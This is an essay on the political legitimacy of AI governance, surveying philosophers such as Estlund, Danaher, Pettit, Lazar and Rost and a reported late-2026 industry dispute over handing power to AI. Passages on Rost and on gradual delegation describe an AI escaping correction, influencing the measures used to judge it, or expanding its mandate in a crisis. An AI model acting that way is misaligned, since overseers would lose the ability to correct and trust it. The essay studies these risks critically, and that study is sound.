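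Bartlett's argument works better against a ruler who governs alone than against modern governments, which use written records, large staffs and computers to make up for the limits of one person's memory. His point about bias is more serious, though the people who build and operate an AI have the same psychological weaknesses and could pass them on to it. He also sets aside the debate about what good government is, which an AI's record would do least to settle.

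The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts even if they really do know more. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), lays out the argument that Estlund wants to resist:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on how well it reaches them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
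3. If those people hold most or all of the power, the procedure is more likely to be legitimate.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate if an elite of knowledgeable people holds power.

Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he thinks it does not follow that they should be in charge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient should stop drinking, for example, but this does not entitle her to take away his alcohol. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

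The objection also applies to the flood system. Its record gives residents good reason to leave, but does not by itself entitle police to drag out a competent adult who prefers to stay. The police have a much better case if her staying would endanger rescuers or her children, but that case depends on the harm to others and not simply on the system's superior knowledge.

### Sætra's magical decision box

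In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) gives a more careful argument for letting AI make policy, based on three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that society should adopt whatever policies are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies in some areas of science, engineering and economic policy. If all three are true, society should let AI make policy in those areas. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, and says his argument fails if AI never reaches that level.

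Sætra separates the political questions from the technical ones by imagining a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has clearly outperformed human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He considers five objections to using it, or an AI like it.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
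|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics to be satisfied | Most people take little part now, and they could still debate society's goals |
| People will not see a government as legitimate if they take no part in it | Everyone could help choose the goals, and everyone would be equally excluded from making the policies |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing | This would also rule out self-driving cars and automatic brake assistance |
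| People cannot understand how AI reaches its decisions | Politicians already rely on experts they do not fully understand, and people can judge the results |
| Nobody is clearly accountable | A human council or the companies that make the AI could be |

He calls his defence shallow because it leaves out privacy, bias and loss of freedom. It also requires that people keep control of society's fundamental goals through a democratic process, and that they can supervise the AI, intervene and scale it back. He notes that machine-learning systems trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble when people's behaviour changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. He also accepts that giving power to an AI gives some of that power to the companies and individuals who built the system.

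His second objection is weaker than it should be because it concerns only whether people see the government as legitimate, not whether it has a right to rule. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that writers on automated decisions often confuse the two.

The larger problem is separating goals from policies. Sætra's examples include the AI Economist, a program that found tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation. As long as a policy can improve both, people need only say that they want both. Once any further gain in equality reduces productivity, somebody has to decide how much productivity to give up. Citizens could vote on the exact trade-off, but they would have to settle thousands of others, such as safety against privacy and hospitals against schools. If the AI settles them, it is in practice choosing many of society's values. Sætra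 says that technical questions are also political, so his condition may require much more human decision-making than his picture of an AI technocracy suggests.

His reply on accountability is also incomplete. A council could lose its job when a policy fails, but Bovens's account also requires someone to explain and justify the decision. The council could report that the box had always worked before. That might be enough for a traffic-light schedule, but it would be a poor answer to someone whose town would be abandoned under the box's plan.

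Sætra has since become more guarded. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he sees some hope in AI but also serious dangers. Interviewed on the podcast Pondering AI, he describes his more recent work as criticism of the idea that people can "optimize away" social and political problems.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher uses "algocracy" more broadly than rule by AI. For him it includes any system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part, even if an official signs the final order. His main worry is not that such systems collect data secretly, but that people cannot understand their reasoning. He argues as follows:

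1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less room to do either.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher defends the first premise by appealing to people's moral equality. Suppose an algorithm chooses whose taxes to audit. He thinks that if the state is going to use force against citizens, it must let them examine and challenge the factors the algorithm relies on, not just tell them that it picks the most likely evaders. He does not require that they follow every line of code.

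Danaher gives several reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. When a system learns its own rules from data, even its programmers often cannot find out why it produced a result. Algorithms also interact, so someone who understood each one might still not understand their combined effects. As a small example, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a saucepan. This is efficient, and workers know roughly what the software is for, but they cannot find anything without it. He fears that public institutions could gradually become like this.

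Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, so governments may sometimes be justified in using algorithms even if people understand less about how decisions are made. A good algorithm could catch more tax evaders. It could also treat people more fairly than biased officials do, provided its designers didn't build in the same biases.

Danaher is pessimistic about ways of keeping people involved. The European Union's 1995 data-protection directive generally gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, but a human reviewer can do little with a system that nobody understands. If only specialists understand it, judges and citizens must trust the specialists, and the result is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Danaher also considers giving everyone an AI assistant to explain the other algorithms. Chatbots have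 made this far more practical than it was in 2016, but they do not remove his worry that people would defer to their assistants.

Bartek Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, thinks governments have good reasons to use algorithmic decision support despite Danaher's argument. He approaches the conflict by asking what voters and policymakers can be expected to know. The question is fair because hardly any voters could explain how human tax inspectors choose their targets either. Danaher answers that this existing ignorance is a compromise and does not justify accepting more. How persuasive that answer is depends on how much better the algorithm's results are.

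In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Mikhail Volkov (2025) challenges the first premise more directly. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For example, a minister who closes a laboratory and refuses to say why may violate a duty to answer to its staff. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument.

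Volkov is probably right that opacity matters mainly because of what it prevents people from doing. But this helps the defender of algocracy less than it may seem, because a ministry that installs an opaque system still has duties. A paper summarised on the website Private Law Theory argues that using automated systems can violate the duties of consideration that decision-makers owe. Volkov's reply is stronger after a complete handover, when no official makes the decision. Even then, the people who agreed to the handover may have had no right to give up everyone else's claim to an answer.

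### Who has to authorise the decision

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), Joe Slater imagines an AI named Landru that tracks what people want and designs policies that nearly everyone considers better than those of politicians. Eventually the public votes to let it decide everything. Slater stipulates that Landru governs well and responds to public opinion faster than any parliament could. He still thinks something important is missing, because the people no longer authorise the decisions.

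Slater compares this with an assistant who orders new furniture without asking his employer. She can reasonably object, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. If she had told the assistant to make all such decisions, she would have no complaint against him, but the decisions would still not be hers. Slater thinks the same applies to a society. To be autonomous, its people must be responsible for the shape of their common life, and they cannot be if they know nothing about the policies or the reasons for them.

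Slater therefore requires that the public authorise policies regularly and with enough information. He does not say exactly how often, but he doubts that a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would be enough. An AI could still draft laws if it gave reasons that at least some people could understand and explain to the rest, and the public then had a say on the laws. Electing representatives can also count as authorisation.

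The comparison with the employer is imperfect, because a society does not have a single will. Someone who loses a vote has not authorised the result the way the employer authorises a purchase. Slater relies on the idea that groups can be autonomous much as individuals can, and he admits that this raises difficult questions. Raz's independence condition has the same problem when it is applied to politics rather than private life. A resident who loses a vote on moving the town uphill has not decided for herself, though she took part in the decision.

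### What explainable AI would change

Suppose engineers could build a governing AI that gave its real reasons for each decision in terms most adults could follow. That would remove Sætra's transparency objection and the part of Danaher's argument that concerns understanding. Slater's public could cast an informed vote. Courts and parliaments could question the AI's reasons, although they would still need the power to act on what they found. Perceived legitimacy would probably rise too. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct.

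If only specialists could follow the explanations, the gain would be smaller, because everyone else would have to trust the specialists. Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to those "on whose behalf or by whose licence they act". In a democracy this means the public, not only the person whose permit an algorithm has refused. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

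Even if an AI explained its decisions perfectly, other objections would remain. A researcher whose laboratory an AI has closed might understand why and still reject the standard behind the decision, such as how it weighs a small risk of an outbreak against a new vaccine. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that citizens cannot be expected to go along with algorithms whose standards they may reasonably reject. People would also still have less voice in politics and fewer opportunities for civic engagement, the harms discussed in *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut*.

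Clear explanations would also leave Estlund's objection unanswered, because explaining a decision well does not give an expert the authority to make it. Lazar similarly thinks that power in general must be exercised by the right people, as well as for the right purposes and in the right way, because otherwise a people cannot govern itself. An AI that nobody had authorised would not gain authority by explaining its decisions clearly. Nor would its explanations end what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, which is being subject to a power that could interfere at will.

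## The case that only self-government makes order legitimate

One long-standing view is that an authority's right to rule comes from the people who must obey it, rather than from good results or clear explanations. Most modern defenders of this view think people need real control over whoever governs them now, whether or not their ancestors agreed to a contract. They therefore think an AI that governed well but was not under the people's control would have no right to govern.

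### Locke and Rousseau on consent and force

John Locke argues in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. Consent may be express, like an oath of allegiance, or tacit. Owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even just travelling on its roads counts as tacit consent, and obliges a person to obey its laws while they do so. Someone who has consented only tacitly can sell their land and leave, while express consent makes a person a permanent member of the society.

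Hobbes thinks a promise to obey a conqueror is binding. Locke disagrees, and compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and makes the owner sign over his estate at knifepoint. The signature gives the robber no right to the estate, and a king who did the same would have no better claim. Even the winner of a just war gains power only over those who took part in the injustice, not over their children. By this reasoning, a superpower that imposed surveillance on the world during an emergency would not gain the right to continue just because everyone had submitted.

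Locke also thinks people may replace rulers who try to take their property or subject them to arbitrary power. He expects them to put up with a great deal first, but he lets them judge when the rulers have gone too far. They do not have to wait until the tyranny is complete, because by then it may be too late to escape it. Acting early matters more with an AI authority than it did with a king, because people with good reason to rebel may not still be able to fight, as Locke could assume they would be.

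Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force cannot create a right. If it could, the right would pass to anyone who became stronger, and people would lose their duty to obey as soon as they could safely disobey. A man robbed at gunpoint has to hand over his purse, but he has no duty to do so if he can find a way to keep it. Rousseau answers writers who defended despots for keeping the peace by pointing out that dungeons are peaceful too, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived peacefully while they waited to be eaten.

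Rousseau is much stricter than Locke about delegation. He says a people can hand over power but not its will. It may appoint officials to carry out the laws, but it must make the laws itself, not through elected representatives. In his view, a people that simply promised to obey a master would cease to be a people. A referendum that gave every governing decision to an AI would therefore be void, however large the majority. Having an AI enforce a charter might be acceptable if citizens voted on the charter and could change it. However, almost no modern state meets Rousseau's standard, so failing it does not distinguish government by AI from government by an ordinary parliament.

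### Hume's objection and Rawls's answer

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume objects that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's revolution of 1688, he writes, the majority of a group of about seven hundred changed the government for nearly ten million people. He also rejects the idea that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its country, because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compares him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Under a world government, people could not emigrate even in theory.

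Hume also thinks that a promise would not explain why people should obey governments. They ought to keep promises because society could not survive if they didn't, and they ought to obey governments for the same reason. He accepts that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but says that governments have almost never had it.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls accepts part of this argument, agreeing that a right to emigrate does not make people's acceptance of their government free. He therefore looks for terms that people could accept, whether or not they ever did. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own wealth, talents or religion. *Political Liberalism* adds that rulers are legitimate only if they act under a constitution whose essentials all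 citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. On fundamental matters, rulers must also be able to give "public reasons", which citizens with different religions and philosophies can understand and accept.

Ronald Dworkin objects in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin still finds Rawls's thought experiment useful as a way to show what equal concern for people requires, but not as an agreement that binds anyone.

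Dworkin's objection matters for AI because a good enough system might accurately predict what reasonable citizens would accept. A government could use these predictions to decide what to propose, but it could not treat them as the citizens' agreement.

Hume and Dworkin together make it hard to base authority on a contract, real or imagined. But in both of their examples, someone had no effective way to refuse, which suggests a better test. A government's bad origins matter less if its citizens can now question it, vote it out and change its powers. West Germany's 1949 constitution needed the occupying powers' approval and never went to a national referendum, but few people would call today's German government illegitimate for that reason. By the same test, a free and fair vote to set up an AI authority would do little to make it legitimate once people had lost the power to refuse what it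 did.

### The kindly master

Pettit gives a reason why this power matters even if people never need to use it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. He considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because he can do as he likes only for as long as his master allows it, and he has every reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him.

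Laws also interfere with people, but Pettit thinks they need not dominate anyone. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that a state avoids domination if its citizens share control of it equally. His rough test is whether someone can put a decision that goes against her down to bad luck, rather than to a will that she and her fellow citizens cannot check.

Suppose an AI authority controls pathogen research and has never closed a laboratory without good reason. A researcher there is in much the same position as a slave with a kind master, because the AI's good values are the only thing protecting her. Those values might be more stable than a human master's moods, or than any constitution, but if they changed, or had been slightly wrong from the start, neither she nor anyone else could do anything about it.

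Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, worries about AI power but doesn't accept Pettit's standard, because he thinks ruling out every possibility of interference is neither possible nor desirable. A large enough group of citizens could always gang up on the rest, so under a very strict version of the standard, domination would be everywhere. Lazar prefers to define liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. By that definition, people under an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of abusing its power each year would be safer than people under most human governments. If he is right about liberty, the strongest objections to a reliably benevolent AI concern equality and self-determination instead.

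### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that institutions must advance everyone's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that they do. The second requirement matters because people disagree about what their interests are and tend to favour their own. Christiano thinks an equal say in making the laws is a form of equal treatment that people can recognise despite these disagreements. A ruler who overrides the vote because he knows better puts his own judgement above everyone else's.

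Imagine that an AI distributes hospital funding and gives every citizen's interests the same weight. A small town loses its hospital. The residents cannot tell whether the AI weighed their interests fairly or its operators favoured the city, since the hospital would have closed either way. An independent audit might reassure them about that. But the AI also had to choose whether to equalise spending per person, travel times or life expectancy, and people in the town and the city would probably disagree about which was fairest. Christiano argues that they should settle this together as equals.

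Voters who dislike a government's priorities can remove it together, even though one vote among ten million gives a person almost no influence. An AI that interviewed every resident for an hour might take each person's views into account much better than any election, but the AI would still decide how much those views counted.

### Lazar on who may govern

According to Lazar, the right people to govern are those whom the governed have authorised through democratic processes. This authorisation works somewhat like consent, in that it makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong. It has to be informed. It also has to be public, partly so that people can tell whether it still holds and withdraw it if they want to.

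Lazar illustrates this with a town that decides to appoint a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, but keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, and she has no way to check that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know who has it.

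In another of Lazar's examples, a man makes every decision by following his astrologer's cryptic advice, and by luck his life goes very well. Lazar thinks the man is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good, because the man does not know or endorse the reasons for his choices. A community that relies on an AI whose reasons it cannot understand is in a similar position. This could be true even if the AI is very reliable and succeeds for better reasons than luck.

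A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a mysterious drug over a well-understood one that is less effective. Lazar replies that researchers can test the drug in trials, and that patients usually have good reasons to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. Government often lacks these advantages. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts he will be rearrested, nobody will find out what he would have done if released. Lazar adds that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, simply because he is a dictator.

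Lazar's argument allows some uses of AI in government. He is writing mainly about officials and companies that govern through opaque systems. He thinks citizens need to be able to find out which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and who authorised the decision, but they do not need to understand how the model works inside. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, for example, an automated system sent thousands of demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that it had calculated the debts by averaging people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. He thinks existing technology can provide the information citizens need.

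Rule by AI would be much less likely to meet the same standard. Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from each decision back to the people. After a complete handover, the trail might end at a single vote taken decades earlier, which nobody had a practical way to reverse.

### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen if the AI were far more capable than the people overseeing it. His example is a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all their remaining powers, people can suspend or abolish the role, and it lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, each of which he first tries on an existing institution.

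| Test | What it requires | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible justification for its power | The COMPAS program in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains its acts and can face consequences | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Dictators in the Roman republic | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
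| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

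Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however engineers built the system. He thinks political theorists already know how to approach two of the four structural failures. Several AI systems could check one another, so that a single failure would not cause everything to fail, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Existing theories of government were never designed to handle the other two.

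One of these concerns public reason. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to read the AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow it even with full access. Engineers may be able to solve opacity, but Rost expects a superintelligent authority to be incomprehensible, because people would be giving it power precisely for its ability to think in ways they cannot. This conclusion seems too quick, because finding a good answer is often much harder than checking one. An AI might compare a million possible flood defences and still be able to justify its choice with a few considerations that a town council could weigh. Rost accepts that the problem would be technical if it turned out to be opacity.

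The other problem concerns domination. When a human institution dominates people, they can narrow its mandate, strengthen its overseers or replace its officials. None of this would help if an AI dominated people simply by being far more capable than they are. Rost thinks Pettit's theory has no answer here, because Pettit never had to ask how people could contest the decisions of something so capable.

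Rost also argues that the checks on such an authority would tend to fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a parliamentary committee, and politicians can still decline to reappoint its governor. The checks on a superintelligent authority would all depend on whether its overseers could judge its performance for themselves. If they could not, they would be unable to assess its published documents or its answers to their questions, and they would not know when to penalize it.

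Suppose three checks each miss a serious abuse one time in ten. If they are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If they all depend on the same ability, and fail whenever it fails, all three will miss it one time in ten, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

Critics could call Rost's result circular, since he takes his tests from theories of democracy and then applies them to something no human can fully understand. He answers that existing institutions score differently on the tests, so the tests are not rigged. This is only a partial answer, because it shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions but not that an AI must pass them to govern legitimately. Someone who cares only about outcomes would reject some of the tests.

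### Courts and central banks

Rost's main premise is that theories of government assume a rough equality of understanding between rulers and ruled. Taken literally, this does not fit some institutions that democracies already accept. Most voters could not explain how a central bank chooses an interest rate, and very few would get through a 200-page judgment. Rost would say that a diligent reader could follow the judgment in principle, because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. But hardly anybody does, and courts probably do not owe their legitimacy to the few who do.

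It seems to matter more that somebody outside the institution understands it well enough to challenge it. Academic economists and legislators' advisers can tell when a central bank's explanation is poor. A bank with an inflation target also has a public measure of success, and the legislature can change the bank's mandate. Courts have no such measure of whether a constitutional ruling was correct, so they rely more heavily on written reasons, dissenting judges, appeals and criticism from other lawyers. The premise is therefore more plausible if it requires rough equality between the rulers and some independent critics whom the public has reason to trust.

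On this version, it would be easier to hold an AI accountable for setting interest rates than for deciding constitutional cases. Parliament could choose the inflation target, and a separate statistics office could report whether the AI had met it. Rost warns that even this would not be safe at every level of ability, because a far more capable system could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. Other AI systems might replace the independent economists, but the public would then have to decide whether to trust these AI critics, which might share the first system's flaws. Rost leaves AI critics out of his main case, but thinks any workable proposal would probably need them.

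Overseers can also stop something they do not fully understand. A parliament can abolish a central bank without being better at monetary policy. Rost replies that a formal power to override is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. Part of that ability is knowing when to override, as the American case *State v. Loomis* (2016) suggests. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, but not to let it determine the sentence. This rule was realistic for COMPAS, which later research found to be no more accurate than untrained volunteers. But if a program were right much more often than judges, a judge who overruled it would usually be making a mistake. She would still have the power to overrule it, but would find it harder and harder to justify doing so.

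### The handover dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should hand power over to AI. Early that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He also said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future.

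On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." His post followed an Anthropic mathematician's announcement that, working with Claude, he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Wang called for the whole industry to change course, but the statistician Will Fithian pointed out, in comments reported by Common Dreams, that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted democratic governments, not technology companies, to set the agenda.

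Three days later, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that people would and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report relied on unnamed sources and Anthropic disputed it. A company spokesperson said Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that Anthropic trained Claude to preserve it. Axios also mentioned an old company slide, made public during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

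Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit published in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". The argument is close to Lazar's view of the wise dictator, and it would rule out an AI authority however good its results were.

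Amodei then distinguished governing from doing tasks. He opposes letting AI run the world, but has mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thinks such automation will save many lives, though he would consider limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors. He also accused some rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

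Critics cited some of Amodei's earlier remarks, which his post did not address. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, people want to "turn it over" to AI. In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give people orders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Neither remark clearly contradicts him, since the first may concern tasks such as medical diagnosis and the second is a prediction, not a recommendation. But both show how much authority people might give to AI without deciding to let it govern.

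In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi calls the Axios report's framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's answer consistent with his other public statements. Thezvi is more worried that none of the companies has a workable alternative. He thinks every plan for staying in charge of superintelligent AI would either lead to something worse than a handover or soon break down, and that the best course is not to build such systems. Even if he is correct about what is feasible, that gives nobody a right to carry out a handover.

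A different objection is that people had no say in whether companies should build this technology. The newsletter Obsolete argues that a legitimate democratic process would have started with that decision, and that Amodei and others have made it for everyone. When Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, the company still decided how to use their answers. Amodei himself said in a 2025 interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making such decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he said nobody had, according to HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley*.

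The objection applies to all the leading companies. Nobody held a referendum before the car or the internet either, and democracies usually regulate inventions after they appear. But that practice relies on people being able to change their minds later. If superintelligent AI might remove that ability, as several of these executives say, the case for asking the public first is much stronger.

In a 30 November essay credited partly to Altman, OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. It argued that a system far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if it were perfectly aligned with human values. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company would let these limits change as safety methods improved. OpenAI reached a conclusion similar to Rost's, that good intentions would not be enough if the gap in ability became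 too wide.

### Whether small tasks add up to government

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks control could pass to AI systems without anybody choosing it. He adapted the argument from a Harvard lecture into an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It also appeared as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and invest the money. If human managers only slow it down, its owners will have a strong incentive to remove them, and competitors will have the same incentive to remove theirs. Each decision to delegate can be sensible, but together they could leave people without effective authority over much of their civilisation, even if no AI rebels. Writers on gradual disempowerment make a similar argument.

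Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean a common belief in the AI industry that people will inevitably lose their primacy, or at least that it is hard to imagine how they could keep it. He does not claim that everyone who believes this welcomes it. He rejects the belief because people built civilisation and have inherited it from their ancestors, and because a person does not lose her standing as a citizen when her neighbour has better judgement, so she should not lose it when a machine does.

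The second reason, which concerns standing, is stronger because it does not depend on history or on AI remaining worse than people at anything. The first is open to the objections that having built something does not always give people the right to run it, and that AI systems have also learned from the human record. The argument about standing is close to Estlund's objection to rule by experts, but it shows only that people would keep the right to govern themselves, not that they would be able to. The Harvard Salient's hostile account of the lecture, *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, reports that Ball's remedies included restricting AI knowledge to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Such measures might keep people in charge while giving most of them little say.

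Ball's argument challenges Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks. Suppose a health ministry uses AI to read DNA orders, rank the suspicious ones, recommend which laboratories to close, and write the reasons. All of these are tasks, and an official signs every closure. But if she must review 400 files in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Unless she can investigate some of them properly and refuse to sign without being punished for the delay, the AI is in practice deciding who may do research.

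This can happen without any change in the law. Lazar describes how governments left the enforcement of online copyright largely to the big platforms, which usually avoid liability if they remove pirated material promptly. The platforms built software to do this and, to keep their costs and legal risks low, removed more than the law required. Lazar concludes that they were rewriting copyright law without the authority to do so. Small effects on individuals can also add up to a great deal of power. Lazar's example is a system that shifts each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent. No single voter would notice, but in a closely divided country the system could decide the election.

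Rost identifies three ways in which an AI with a limited mandate might come to govern much more. Legislatures might vote to give it more to do because it had worked well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Or it might expand because problems overlap, so that an AI responsible for pandemics also becomes involved in travel, farming and schools. The first is awkward for defenders of self-government, since a democratic vote would authorise every step. But if each vote concerns only one new responsibility, the voters may never get to consider the whole arrangement.

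Amodei's distinction is still useful, since asking an AI to design a drug is different from asking it to decide how much a society should spend on medicine. Whether a task counts as governing depends mainly on whether people still choose the goal, can reject the result, and could take the work back without more disruption than they would accept. The task's size or difficulty does not settle the question. By that standard, a task can turn into government over time even if the software never changes, for example because the people who used to do it have retired and nobody has trained replacements.

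Amodei says that no single decision-maker should settle such questions, and that governments, companies and individual consumers will each settle some of them. That is reasonable for most uses of AI, and much better than leaving everything to one company, but it also means that nobody is responsible for keeping track of what those decisions add up to. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman sees a related danger and wants companies to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control, and to take account of the competitive pressure behind them.

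The European Union has already tried to give lower levels of government a way to object when a higher one takes on too much. If enough national parliaments complain that a proposed law is a matter for member states, the European Commission must review it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission denied that the proposal had overstepped its role and cited a lack of political support among governments, and it could legally have gone ahead. Rost takes this as a warning that a procedure for objecting may do little by itself to keep an authority within its limits.

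## The case for powerful authority under enforceable limits

A procedure for objecting may be a weak limit on power, but stronger limits are possible. Some people want a state powerful enough to stop a pathogen attack, with courts, legislatures and citizens who can stop the state. They think order and liberty can grow together as long as neither the state nor those who check it become too much more powerful than the other.

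### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, is the best-known account of how this can happen. They borrow Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan. An absent Leviathan is too weak to protect people from one another. A despotic Leviathan is strong enough to do so, but people have no protection against its power. A shackled Leviathan is also strong, but so are the citizens and organisations that hold it to account. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty lasts only under a shackled Leviathan, in a narrow corridor between disorder and despotism.

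State and society have to keep pace with each other to stay in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is. According to a review for the Cato Institute, new problems lead people to demand more from the state, and they then need more power over it to keep it shackled.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turn the idea into a mathematical model in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*. An elite builds up the state's capacity, for example its tax offices, while society builds up its own capacity to organise. Both kinds of capacity benefit the country, but each side also uses its own in a contest for power, and the winner sets policy. Capacity becomes easier to add once a side has enough, so small early differences can grow into large ones. In the long run, a country ends up with a weak state,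 a despotic state or an inclusive state, their term here for a shackled one. Their historical examples are Montenegro, Prussia and Switzerland, respectively.

The model predicts that the inclusive state ends up with the most capacity, because its rulers have to keep up with strong citizens, whereas rulers who have subdued society have less reason to go on improving the state. In the model, the same change can also have opposite effects in different countries. A camera network might help a weak state to control its warlords and enter the corridor, but it could tip a balanced country into despotism. It is unclear whether the inclusive state would still end up with the most capacity under advanced AI. If AI made state capacity much easier to build, a despot might keep adding to it even without a rival at home.

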